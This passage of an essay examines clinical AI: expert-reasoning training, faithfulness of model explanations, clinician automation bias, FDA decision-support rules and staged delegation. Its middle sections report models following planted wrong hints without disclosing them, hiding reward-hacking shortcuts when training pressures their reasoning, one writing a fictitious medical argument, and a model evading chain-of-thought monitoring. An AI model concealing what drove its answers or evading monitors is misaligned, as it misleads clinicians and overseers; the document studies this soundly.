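The paper gives the standard formulas for all three measures but no counts, so readers can't tell which figure is wrong. The scores for OpenAI's o3, one of the comparison models, are consistent with each other and fit a set of 64 slides, 24 of them cancerous, on which o3 found 21 cancers, missed 3 and raised 24 false alarms. If Pathologist-o3 judged a similar set, correcting any one of its scores would give a very different account of its performance.

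| Scores taken as correct | Implied third score | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Recall 100%, precision 84.5% | Accuracy about 93% | No missed cancers and few false alarms |
| Recall 100%, accuracy 75.4% | Precision about 60% | No missed cancers, but two in five alarms are false |
| Precision 84.5%, accuracy 75.4% | Recall about 40% | More than half of the cancers missed |

The reported precision of 84.48% equals 49/58, and the accuracy of 75.38% equals 49/65. Someone may have calculated both from the same 49 correct positive verdicts and left the correctly cleared slides out of the accuracy figure. However, 49 cancerous slides would not match the 24 that o3's scores imply. Exame's *IA aprende a 'pensar' como médicos e melhora busca por câncer* (2026), a news report on the published study, repeats the recall and precision and describes both as counts of slides. The accuracy figure is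 therefore the most likely error, but only the underlying counts could confirm it.

On an outside collection of Swedish slides, the system had 97.6% recall, 62.9% precision and 69.4% accuracy. These scores imply that about half the slides were cancerous and that the system raised a false alarm on roughly 60% of the healthy ones. Such a system could help a pathologist decide where to look, but the pathologist would need to check its results.

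### Does training on reasons improve results?

Written reasons can make an AI system more accurate even if they are not the reasons the expert acted on. A model may learn a useful rule from a doctor's textbook explanation even if the doctor didn't think of that rule when making the decision, while it may learn almost nothing from an honest explanation such as "it looked wrong to me."

In *Closing Reasoning Gaps in Clinical Agents with Differential Reasoning Learning*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare an AI agent's reasoning with a reference explanation of the same case. Software turns both into diagrams that link facts to possible diagnoses and actions. A language model then identifies what the agent missed, invented or connected wrongly, and writes an instruction for future cases. For example, if the agent overlooks that an elderly patient who fell lives alone, the instruction might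 tell it to assess social support after a fall. The agent receives the most relevant instructions with each new case, without any change to its weights.

The method was 81.3% accurate at predicting which emergency patients would return within nine days and need admission, compared with 57.0% for the best other model. Liu and colleagues report that further tests confirmed a benefit from the reference explanations. But under their method, those explanations can come from physicians, clinical guidelines or a more capable AI model, so the overall gain doesn't measure the value of doctors' own reasons. Some of the gain may also reflect what the agent learned about one hospital's patients, since several models trained on public medical questions did poorly on this task.

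*From Answers to Arguments* (2026) warns that fine-tuning a model on expert-written reasoning may give worse results than prompting it to follow a clear structure. The explanations can be noisy, and the model may copy their style without reasoning any better.

Other developers improve diagnosis without using physicians' reasons. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) used explanations written by the model DeepSeek-R1 as training data, which improved diagnosis. A later stage favoured explanations that ended in the correct answer, so a flawed argument that reached the right disease could still count as a good example. *Medical Reasoning in the Era of LLMs* (2025), a review, cautions that training on unchecked AI explanations can produce fluent but logically flawed reasoning.

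*Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) goes further and gives the AI that writes the explanations the correct diagnosis in advance. Its instructions are to save any explicit use of the answer until the end. For one version of the training set, a filter also deletes phrases that give the answer away. The AI still has the diagnosis while it writes, much as Gemini had information about where each pathologist had looked. A smaller model may learn useful medical associations from these explanations, but they don't record how anyone reached the diagnosis.

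*MedGuideX* (2026) assesses explanations separately from answers. The researchers measured how many of the steps in clinicians' written reasoning also appeared in their model's explanation. A physician also compared the model's explanations with GPT-5.0's in 30 cases that both had diagnosed correctly, without knowing which model wrote which. The researchers conclude that training with clinical guidelines improved their model's reasoning in ways that accuracy scores don't measure.

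Both measures give high scores to explanations that a doctor would recognise as good, but they cannot show whether the clinician's written reasons were complete or whether the model's explanation reflects how it reached its answer. When the surgeons taught, they left out decisions they made automatically. If clinicians do the same when they write, a model could match their explanations perfectly without having learned to make those decisions.

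Researchers could test doctors' own reasons more fairly by training the same model four times on identical cases, once with the doctors' reasons, once with AI-drafted reasons, once with reasons swapped between cases, and once with none. This would show whether the doctors' reasons improve the model's performance, but not whether they are true. To test that, researchers would have to change the feature a doctor cited and see whether the doctor's decision changed too.

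### Better ways to record reasons

Developers can combine several methods, since each one misses different things.

| Method | What it can add | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud during the task | What the expert was attending to at the time | Steps the expert performs without noticing |
| Structured interview, using the recording | Steps that the expert omits until someone asks | Some automated steps; the expert may also invent a reason |
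| Counterfactual question ("What would have changed your decision?") | Where a rule stops applying | Influences the expert doesn't know about |
| Several experts | Steps that one person forgets | Steps that everyone forgets |
| Recorded disagreement | Which decisions are open to dispute | Who is right |

The interviewer should question the expert soon after the task, using the recording to jog her memory. The interviewer can pause it and ask what she saw and which alternatives she considered. A leading question such as "Did you zoom in because of the dark cells?" is risky because she may simply agree.

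Counterfactual questions can reveal an unspoken check, such as the pharmacist's look for a new antibiotic, but the expert is still predicting her own behaviour, so the researcher should test her answer where possible. If a pathologist says she zoomed in because the edge of the node looked broken, the researcher can show her similar slides with intact edges, mixed in with others so she can't guess the purpose. If she zooms in just as often, her stated reason was probably wrong or incomplete. A surgeon can't repeat an operation with different anatomy, but she can watch altered scenes in a simulator and say when she would stop.

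When several experts take part, the researchers should interview them separately before the experts discuss their answers with each other. For the cricothyrotomy course, each of the six surgeons corrected a written version of their own interview. The team then merged the accounts and sent the result to all six surgeons for further changes. *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, a meta-analysis, found that some teams used a modified Delphi process to reach agreement. In a Delphi process, experts typically revise their answers over several rounds after seeing what the others said.

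Agreement among experts is useful for writing a checklist, but it can hide differences in how good clinicians would act. If three pathologists call a region cancerous and two don't, the record should keep all five answers with their reasons. A machine that learned only the majority view would treat a close call as settled. The *Pathology-CoT* recordings average nearly seven viewing sessions per slide, so they could show where pathologists differed, but the team trained its program on the pooled regions from all eight pathologists.

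Each recorded reason should also be labeled with who gave it, whether they gave it during or after the task, and whether an AI drafted it. Without that label, later users can't tell a surgeon's remark at the operating table from a paragraph that a reviewer approved in ten seconds.

Much of the appeal of AI drafts is that they save time. Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate that trained analysts need 30 to 35 hours to capture one hour of focused expertise. At that rate, analysing the 10.6 hours of slide viewing would take more than 300 hours. Reviewing all 5,222 AI-drafted rounds at the speed of the timing test would take about 25. A hospital could use drafts for routine descriptions and keep the long interviews for decisions where a missing reason could seriously harm a patient.

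## Whether a system's stated reasons help a supervisor catch its errors

The argument that recorded reasons make a system safer depends on five claims: experts record their reasons, the system learns them, it acts on them, it states them accurately, and a clinician who reads them stops its mistakes. The table applies each claim to the invented warfarin clinic, where the pharmacist checks whether a patient has started a new antibiotic before she changes a dose.

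| Claim | What it requires in the clinic | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Experts record their reasons | The pharmacist mentions the antibiotic check | She makes the check silently |
| The system learns them | It learns that a new antibiotic changes the decision | It learns only that such sentences are common |
| It acts on them | It leaves the dose alone when it finds an antibiotic | It cuts the dose whenever the INR is high |
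| It states them truly | Its explanation names whatever decided the dose | It writes "no new antibiotic" without using the medication list |
| A clinician stops its mistakes | The pharmacist spots the bad explanation and cancels the order | She accepts it because it sounds right |

The first claim in the chain, that experts record the decisive reason for each decision, is weak. The surgeons who taught colonoscopy on film described fewer than half of their decisions, and some recorded reasons are an AI's guesses. If experts recorded the decisive reason 40% of the time, and each of the other four claims held 90% of the time, independently, all five would hold for about 26% of decisions. If experts always recorded the decisive reason, all five would hold for about 66%.

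A system may choose the right dose even if its stated reasons don't lead to that dose. But a supervisor can't count on those reasons to reveal when the dose is wrong.

### Learning the words and the actions separately

*Thought Cloning* (2023) is an early and hopeful attempt to teach a machine reasons along with actions. Its training data pair each moment of a demonstration with a thought in words. One network, the thought generator, writes the next thought. A second network, the action generator, chooses what to do:

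thought = U(task, everything seen so far, earlier thoughts)

action = L(task, current scene, thought)

Training reduces two errors together, in roughly this form:

total error = action error + α × thought error

Here α sets how much the words count in training. The agent, which moved around a simulated world of rooms and coloured objects, learned faster than one that copied only the actions. The researchers could also halt it when its stated thoughts included a forbidden action. However, the thoughts it was trained on came from a program that solved the tasks, so they were complete and accurate, unlike a surgeon's commentary.

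The action generator receives the task and the scene as well as the thought, so it can achieve a low total error without using the thought. If nearly every patient in the warfarin recordings had a slightly high INR, was not taking an antibiotic and had their dose cut by 10%, the action generator could learn to cut the dose based on the INR alone. The thought generator could learn to write "no new antibiotic" because the pharmacists usually said so. Both generators would have low error on the stored recordings, and the fault would appear only when a patient had started an antibiotic.

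Developers could prevent this by giving the action generator only the thought. That might work for a warfarin order, since one sentence can contain everything the order needs, but it would not work for stitching, because no sentence describes a needle's position precisely enough. A surgical policy also needs the images, and its actions may then depend on the images alone.

Engineers can test whether the thought generator's words affect the system's action by changing only those words, as they can with the gallbladder robot's written instructions. Even if the action changes, the generator may have produced its original words because of an irrelevant cue, such as the colour of a surgical drape.

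### Changing the question and watching the explanation

Researchers usually can't look inside a commercial language model, but they can change one detail of a question and see whether the answer changes. If it does and the model's explanation never mentions that detail, the explanation has left out something that affected the answer.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) took 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and added a line that pointed to a wrong option, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B".

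| Model | Correct without a hint | Correct with a wrong hint | Answers that moved to the hinted option | Explanations that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 27% | 72% | Almost none |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 17% | 77% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 15% | 82% | Almost none |

A supervisor reading Claude's explanations would have had some warning in about half of the cases, but Claude followed the wrong hints about as often as the other two models did. The researchers used a keyword program to search for mentions of the hints, and it may have missed subtle mentions. All three models are more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

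The hint was also unusually blunt. A model built to follow instructions might reasonably treat it as information from someone who knows the answer. The closest clinical equivalent is a referral letter that names the wrong disease. If the system adopts that diagnosis but justifies it only by the patient's symptoms, the doctor will mistake it for an independent second opinion.

In another test, Afolabi and colleagues had the models quote the part of the question that each reasoning step relied on. They then blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time, which the researchers take as a sign that many steps were justifications added afterwards.

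That evidence is weaker than the evidence from the hint test, because exam questions contain overlapping clues. One question describes a baby with repeated infections, silver hair and a distinctive blood smear. A doctor who used both the hair and the smear could still make the diagnosis if one of them were removed. The researchers also found that removing clues corrected wrong answers more often than it made right answers wrong, but each model had only 8 to 14 wrong answers.

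*Walk the Talk?* (2025) tests models on exam questions in which a second model has changed details about the patient. The researchers compare how much each detail affects a model's answers with how often its explanations cite that detail. A score of 1 means the two match closely, and 0 means they are unrelated. GPT-3.5, an old model, scored 0.50, with a plausible range from 0.18 to 0.77. The more advanced models in the study scored lower. On one question, the patient's mental state on arrival was among the details that most affected a model's answers, but only about one in ten of its explanations cited it.

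Models trained to reason at length also often fail to mention what influenced their answers. Techzine's *Transparency in AI reasoning process falls short* reports tests by Anthropic in which, when the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint, the models learned to choose those answers more than 99% of the time and disclosed this less than 2% of the time. One model wrote a long, fictitious medical argument for the hinted answer.

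Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) that an explanation isn't necessarily false because it omits a hint, since the hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. Similarly, a doctor who hears a colleague suggest pneumonia may listen to the chest more carefully, hear crackles and cite them as her reason. Her explanation leaves out the colleague's suggestion, but the crackles did persuade her. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that, for some of the models Zaman and Srivastava tested, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed on other measures.

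Their objection is a good reason not to read the 25% figure as the share of explanations that are true, but it helps the supervisor less. If the colleague was wrong about pneumonia, the supervisor most needs to know that the diagnosis began with a guess, and the explanation omits this. *Lie to Me* (2026) adds that faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a good score on exam questions wouldn't show that a system's explanations of warfarin doses are faithful.

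### When training shapes the explanations

Training can make faithful explanations less common. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model about a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. The model took shortcuts that let it score well without doing the task properly, and the share it did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

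Wording about shortcuts also became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, then every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the training process, the frequency of this wording stayed roughly constant, so direct training pressure on the reasoning probably caused the change. This was one small run, and Google did not use it in any released model.

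A hospital supplier could cause the same problem by trying to improve its system's explanations. Suppose that doctors grade the explanations and the supplier uses the grades as a training reward. "I followed the referral letter" would get a poor grade, while an argument from the patient's symptoms would get a good one. The system could raise its grades by no longer mentioning the letter while still relying on it for the diagnosis. This would make the explanations less useful for finding errors, even as their grades improved.

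Developers can also reward or penalise a system's written reasoning by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic exposed about 8% of written reasoning to the reward signal while training several models, and the mistake went unnoticed for a long time. A hospital that buys a system should therefore ask whether anyone rewarded or penalised its explanations during training.

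### Do clinicians catch wrong advice when they see reasons?

Even a faithful explanation protects the patient only if the clinician reads it critically, and automation bias can be severe. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions came without reasons, so the experiment shows how much automation bias explanations would have to overcome.

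Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations help clinicians catch an AI system's errors. They randomly assigned 457 US hospital clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations (226 people) or without them (231). The explanations were images that marked the parts of the X-ray the prediction was based on. Each clinician judged nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure.

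An ordinary AI model with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a later review, describes a similar result among 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding image explanations brought it only to 88.5%.

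Marks on an image are a poor substitute for reasons, so these results might not apply to a language model that can set out an argument. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found that written reasons did help. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases.

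| Advice from GPT-4 | How often its diagnosis was correct | Gain in radiologists' accuracy over no AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first choice | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

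Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify errors in the advice. Their results support this in the comparison with a list of five diagnoses, which radiologists followed far too readily, but not in the comparison with a bare diagnosis. Radiologists who saw a bare diagnosis followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw the reasoning.

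Part of the benefit came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned in steps. Radiologists who saw the reasoning also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often. The reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for GPT-4's correctness. But when they kept only the cases in which all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong, the reasoning made no significant difference. They note that this also excluded the cases in which the advice could matter most.

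Sources can be persuasive in the same way as reasons. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 skin-disease questions. After each answer, they saw an AI system's answer with passages from a textbook or guidelines, judged whether the passages supported it, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

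In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they saw no support for the AI in the passages, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a passage supported it. A passage about the right disease or drug can look like proof of a wrong answer, even though no passage could really have supported one. These numbers are small. The researchers also didn't assign the supportive passages at random, so physicians who were already unsure may have been more likely to see support in them.

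The physicians had also committed to an answer before they saw the advice. Hospitals sometimes propose this as protection against automation bias, but it was not enough here.

The radiologists in Spitzer's experiment and the physicians in Chanda's did no better with an AI system than the system did alone, as they should have if they could reliably tell good advice from bad. *AI Consilium* (2026) finds no automatic advantage from pairing clinicians with AI in two other randomised trials. It also cites a study in which AI-written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors.

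None of these experiments tested a system that had learned its reasons from recorded experts. An expert's reasons might be easier to check than GPT-4's, or they might be more persuasive when the system applied them to the wrong patient. A direct trial would give three groups of clinicians the same advice, one group with the expert's reasons, one with AI-drafted reasons and one with no reasons. It would include enough wrong advice to show which group caught the most errors.

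### The US rule on reviewing the basis of advice

The same question bears on which software US law counts as a medical device. Programs that advise clinicians fall outside the definition if they meet four conditions. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued in final form that January, interprets these conditions.

Under the fourth condition, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* reprints, the developer must intend the software to let a health professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, the intended patients, the inputs it needs, and, in plain language, how the developers built and validated it.

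The 2026 version more explicitly allows software to give a single recommendation, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. The experiment with radiologists gives some support for this, since a list of five diagnoses led them to make more errors than a single diagnosis did. A surgeon who has three seconds before a robot applies electric current can't review the basis for the software's decision. Under the new version, the FDA will also consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when it judges whether a clinician can review that basis, according to National Law Review.

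A fluent rationale might seem to satisfy the condition even if it is unfaithful. One could argue that the clinician doesn't need to know how the software reached its answer, as long as the reasons it gives are good. If the INR is 3.6, the patient takes no antibiotic and the clinic's rule prescribes a 10% dose cut, the order is justified however the model produced it.

That argument holds only if the clinician checks the facts and the rationale mentions all the facts that matter. Two rationales for the same warfarin order show the difference:

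| Rationale | What the pharmacist can check |
|---|---|
| "The INR is moderately raised in a stable patient, so a modest reduction with early retesting is appropriate." | Almost nothing without starting again |
| "INR 3.6, target 2 to 3. No antibiotic started since the last test. Clinic rule for 3.1 to 4.0: reduce by 10%." | Each number against the record, and the rule against the clinic's protocol |

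The first sounds more like a doctor, but the second is closer to the purpose of the rule. It would be better still if the record system, not the AI, supplied the medication list and the time the AI opened it. The pharmacist could then see the evidence even if the AI's account of it was wrong. A rationale that didn't mention antibiotics would still give her nothing to check, but the clinic can reduce that risk by deciding in advance which facts every rationale must include.

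The condition also concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible. Its wording doesn't require evidence that clinicians catch errors in practice. A hospital could collect that evidence itself by showing staff recommendations for invented patients, some of them wrong, and counting how many of the wrong ones they stop. It could run the test with and without the rationales, and drop any rationale that makes staff less careful.

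### What rationales can still do

The best argument for recording a system's stated reasons is that they can help an auditor find errors later, even if they don't help a clinician catch them at the time. An auditor has more time than a clinician in the middle of a shift, can read hundreds of explanations together, and can compare them with the patients' outcomes.

A system's explanations can help reveal its errors even if they only sometimes mention the cause. Suppose a system copies a wrong diagnosis from the referral letter in 2% of cases, and its explanation mentions the letter in a quarter of those. A supervisor who reads the explanations case by case gets no warning of three in four of these errors. But an auditor who reads 100 randomly chosen explanations has about a 39% chance of finding at least one of the errors where the explanation mentions the letter, and an auditor who reads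 1,000 has a chance of more than 99%. Finding one could be enough to start an investigation of the others.

The calculation depends on how often the system discloses what it did. If it mentioned the letter in only 2% of the errors, the auditor would have about a 33% chance of finding a mention in 1,000 explanations.

Auditors can also find errors that the system never discloses. A program can compare every statement of "no new antibiotic" with the patient's medication list. If the statement is false for 30 patients, the clinic has found a recurring fault that a pharmacist reading one explanation at a time might mistake for an isolated error. After a patient is harmed, investigators can check the specific claims in the system's rationale against the chart, which they couldn't do if the system gave no reasons.

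AI developers use written reasoning in much this way. *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review by the blogger thezvi, reports that Google counts monitoring this reasoning among its most effective techniques for detecting misbehaviour. The review also finds that Argon can often evade such monitoring, but performs worse on hard tasks when it does. Written reasoning may therefore be more informative when the system needs it to solve the problem than when the system adds it to explain an answer it already has. However, Exame reports a British test in which an AI reviewer missed 19% of violations when it saw only another model's actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning.

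Rationales can also help with teaching. A trainee pharmacist can learn from a correct explanation of why a patient taking an antibiotic needs a different dose of another drug, even if the system didn't use that reasoning to reach its recommendation. A senior colleague needs to check the explanation first, because a plausible mistake would teach the trainee the wrong rule.

Explanations remain useful in these ways only if developers don't target them when correcting the system. If auditors find that a system copies diagnoses from referral letters, the developers should change the demonstrations or instructions that caused it, then test the system on patients whose letters are wrong. If they instead penalised the sentence "I followed the referral letter", auditors might no longer find that sentence even though the system still copied diagnoses.

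## When a clinical task can be handed over

Clinicians often can't catch a system's mistakes in time from the reasons it gives, so a hospital that wants to hand over a task has to rely mainly on evidence of what the system does. The more it hands over, the more evidence it needs. A pharmacist who has to sign a warfarin order drafted by software can still catch a wrong dose, but if the software sends the order itself, the patient may take that dose the same evening.

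### From drafting to acting alone

| Degree of delegation | In the warfarin clinic | In surgery | When a person can stop a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | The system suggests a dose and the pharmacist enters it | Software marks a possible cutting site | Before anything happens |
| Act after approval | The system enters a dose that the pharmacist has approved | The robot makes a cut that the surgeon has approved | Before the action, and sometimes during it |
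| Act under watch | The system works while the pharmacist follows on screen | The robot chooses and makes the cut while the surgeon watches | During the action |
| Act, with later review | The pharmacist checks every order the next day | Seldom acceptable, because nobody can undo a cut | Afterwards, if the harm is reversible |
| Act alone | The clinic checks a few orders each month | The robot operates with no surgeon supervising | Only in time for later patients |

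*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) uses a five-level scale. At level 1, the surgeon controls the robot continuously. A level 2 robot carries out preprogrammed actions within one task, and a level 3 robot also plans the procedure for the individual patient, subject to the surgeon's review. Level 5 is full autonomy. Of the 49 robots cleared in the US between 2015 and 2023, 42 were at level 1, four at level 2 and three at level 3.

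One of those three systems mills bone for joint replacements while the surgeon watches. *Surgery 4.0* puts robotic bone milling at level 4 on a similar scale, so a robot's level depends partly on who assigns it. The level is also a poor guide to danger because, as Lee and colleagues point out, risk depends on the procedure.

*Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends describing four things separately: what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the work proceeds without human input, and who approves, overrides and answers for it. The robot that removed rabbits' appendixes made its own movements, but a surgeon decided when each phase began. A single autonomy level would not show that division. *The robotic PIANO* adds that every automated function should have a declared operating domain, known failure modes, a handover plan and an accountable supervisor. For the warfarin skill, the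 domain would be an INR of 3.1 to 4.0 with no new antibiotic, and the supervisor would be the senior pharmacist.

### Why a system is not like a trainee

Hospitals already hand over tasks gradually when they train doctors. *Integration of Entrustable Professional Activities with the Milestones for Emergency Medicine Residents* describes a scale on which a trainee at first may not perform an activity at all, then may perform it with a supervisor in the room, and then under indirect supervision. *Entrustable Professional Activities in final year undergraduate medical training* describes the upper levels, where the trainee works unsupervised and eventually supervises others.

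Supervisors also adjust their trust to the case. In an example from *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees*, a supervisor might let a student take a history alone from a 29-year-old woman with a cough, but stay in the room for a 49-year-old man with a cough and chest pain. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* argues for treating AI systems the same way, since a model can pass an examination and still fail when faced with local protocols or incomplete information.

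The comparison is useful because it ties trust to one task in one setting. But a supervisor also relies on what she knows about people. A trainee who has handled ten varied patients well can probably handle an eleventh, and he usually notices when a case is beyond his ability and calls for help. His skills also don't change overnight, whereas an AI system's can when its vendor updates it.

The greatest difference between a trainee and a system is that a hospital can copy the system. A trainee who makes 400 dose changes a year and misses a relevant antibiotic in one of every 200 endangers two patients a year. A system with the same fault, making 400,000 changes a year across 1,000 clinics, endangers 2,000. A second opinion from a neighbouring clinic is no protection if that clinic uses the same system. Copying also lets one correction reach every clinic at once, but only after somebody has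 found the fault. Developers should therefore release a system to a few sites first, even if it performs as well as a trainee the hospital would trust.

### What a few successes can prove

In the rabbit study, the robot completed its task in three of four animals. Safety software stopped it in the other, which is counted here as a failure. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 19% to 99%, so the results are consistent with anything from a robot that usually fails to one that almost never does.

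The gallbladder robot SRT-H succeeded on all eight organs. To find the highest failure rate p that this result still allows, with 95% confidence, one solves

(1 − p)⁸ = 0.05

which gives p of about 31%. In other words, a robot that failed nearly a third of the time would still have a 5% chance of eight successes in a row. The same calculation for n cases without a failure gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n.

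| Cases without a failure | Failure rate the result still allows |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24%, or about 1 in 420 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |

A developer who wants to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 cases with no failures, or about 4,700 if one case fails. A robot that performed two operations a day, 250 days a year, would take six years to reach 3,000. A clinic can accept a higher failure rate with a cream that might irritate the skin than with a cut that might sever a bile duct.

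These figures assume that the cases are independent and representative of future patients. Cases from the same hospital tend to resemble each other because they involve the same equipment, staff and habits. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the total number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per hospital and ρ is the correlation between them. If ten hospitals each supply 300 cases and ρ is only 0.01, the 3,000 cases carry about as much information as 750 independent ones.

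Unrepresentative cases are a worse problem, because no formula can correct for patients whom the trial left out. SRT-H's developers excluded organs with abnormal anatomy when they collected demonstrations. If a trial did the same, 3,000 successes would not show how the system performs on patients with abnormal anatomy. Retraining also weakens the evidence, since the earlier cases tested a different set of weights.

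### Evidence before each step

| Before the system may | The hospital should have | What that evidence can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Results from silent running beside clinicians | How clinicians respond to its advice |
| Act after approval | Tests at other hospitals, and on rare and altered cases | Problems nobody thought to include |
| Act under watch | For a robot, closed-loop tests on models and animals, then a small supervised trial | Uncommon failures |
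| Act with later review | A prospective trial that compares patients' outcomes with usual care | Slow changes in patients, staff or software |
| Act alone | A long record of monitoring, with rules for stopping | Harms too rare for the sample |

In silent running, the system receives real cases and records what it would do, but clinicians don't see or follow its output. Their decisions stay independent of it, so reviewers can examine each disagreement without knowing which choice came from the machine. This works well for warfarin orders, but for a surgical policy it measures only offline error, because the surgeon still controls the instruments. Surgical systems therefore also need closed-loop tests. Few of these systems have reached patients. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* cites a review that found no human trials of robots that learn by trial and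 error, and only a few experiments with them in live pigs.

Tests at other hospitals can expose a system that has learned one site's equipment or habits. Testers also have to seek out rare cases. If 2% of patients have just started an antibiotic, a clinic would have to see about 15,000 patients to find 300 of them. Testers can select 300 such cases from several hospitals' records. They should report the results for these cases separately, since a system that failed all 300 could still score 98% across the 15,000.

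A prospective trial should measure what happens to patients. Agreement with a pharmacist is a weak substitute, because the pharmacist may be wrong. In a warfarin trial, researchers could randomly assign clinics to use the system or continue as before, and count bleeds and clots in both groups.

The hospital also has to decide in advance when it would stop using the system. For example, a hospital that tolerates one serious error in 1,000 cases could suspend the system as soon as it finds a sixth within the first 2,000. Chance alone would trigger this rule less than 2% of the time if the true rate were 1 in 1,000, but the rule would trigger about 93% of the time if the rate were five times higher. Six serious errors is a lot to allow, so the hospital should also suspend the system immediately if the system may have caused a death or a severe bleed.

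### The supervisor's task

A supervisor needs enough time to notice a mistake, decide what to do and act before the harm becomes irreversible. A surgeon might need two or three seconds to do this, which is most of the time the robot spent applying electric current in the rabbit operations. Engineers could make the robot wait for the surgeon's approval before it applies current, though this returns part of the task to her.

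A prescribing error needs to be caught before the patient's next dose. A weekly review may be soon enough for a mistake with acne cream but too late for a wrong warfarin dose. A clinic could hold each order for a few hours so that a pharmacist has time to cancel it.

Supervision also becomes harder as the system improves. If one order in 1,000 contains a serious error, a pharmacist who approves 100 orders a day meets an error about once every ten working days. After nine days of correct orders, she is likely to read the next one less carefully. The clinic can measure how many errors she catches by planting invented ones among the real orders, with a safeguard that stops them from reaching patients. If she catches 60% of them, and real errors are equally easy to spot, supervision reduces the rate of serious errors from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,500. Real errors may be subtler, in which case she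 would catch fewer of them.

A supervisor who has stopped doing a task may lose the ability to take over. *AI in the OR* (Congdon, 2026) reports a spine surgeon's concern that training programmes must still teach basic skills as operating rooms gain more technology. Hospitals that delegate a task should therefore have people continue to do some of the cases, including difficult ones.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

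In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. Doctronic's proposal describes training on established medical protocols, so the pilot is more relevant to delegation than to learning from demonstrations. The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived the requirements and the FDA signalled it did not plan to intervene.

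The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out terms for automated prescription renewal. A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The system checks her prescription against an outside database, asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent tests, and then either renews the prescription for up to 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. The hypothetical warfarin skill would fall outside the agreement because it changes doses. The original list of 192 drugs also omits warfarin, although it includes the newer blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban.

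Utah has since gone further with a second pilot, in which the company Nolla Health began offering new AI-written prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels in October, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Both pilots reduce supervision in stages.

| Physician's review | Doctronic renewals | Nolla acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
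| Every prescription, before it reaches the pharmacy | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Every prescription, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| A sample | 5–10% each month | At least 10% each month |

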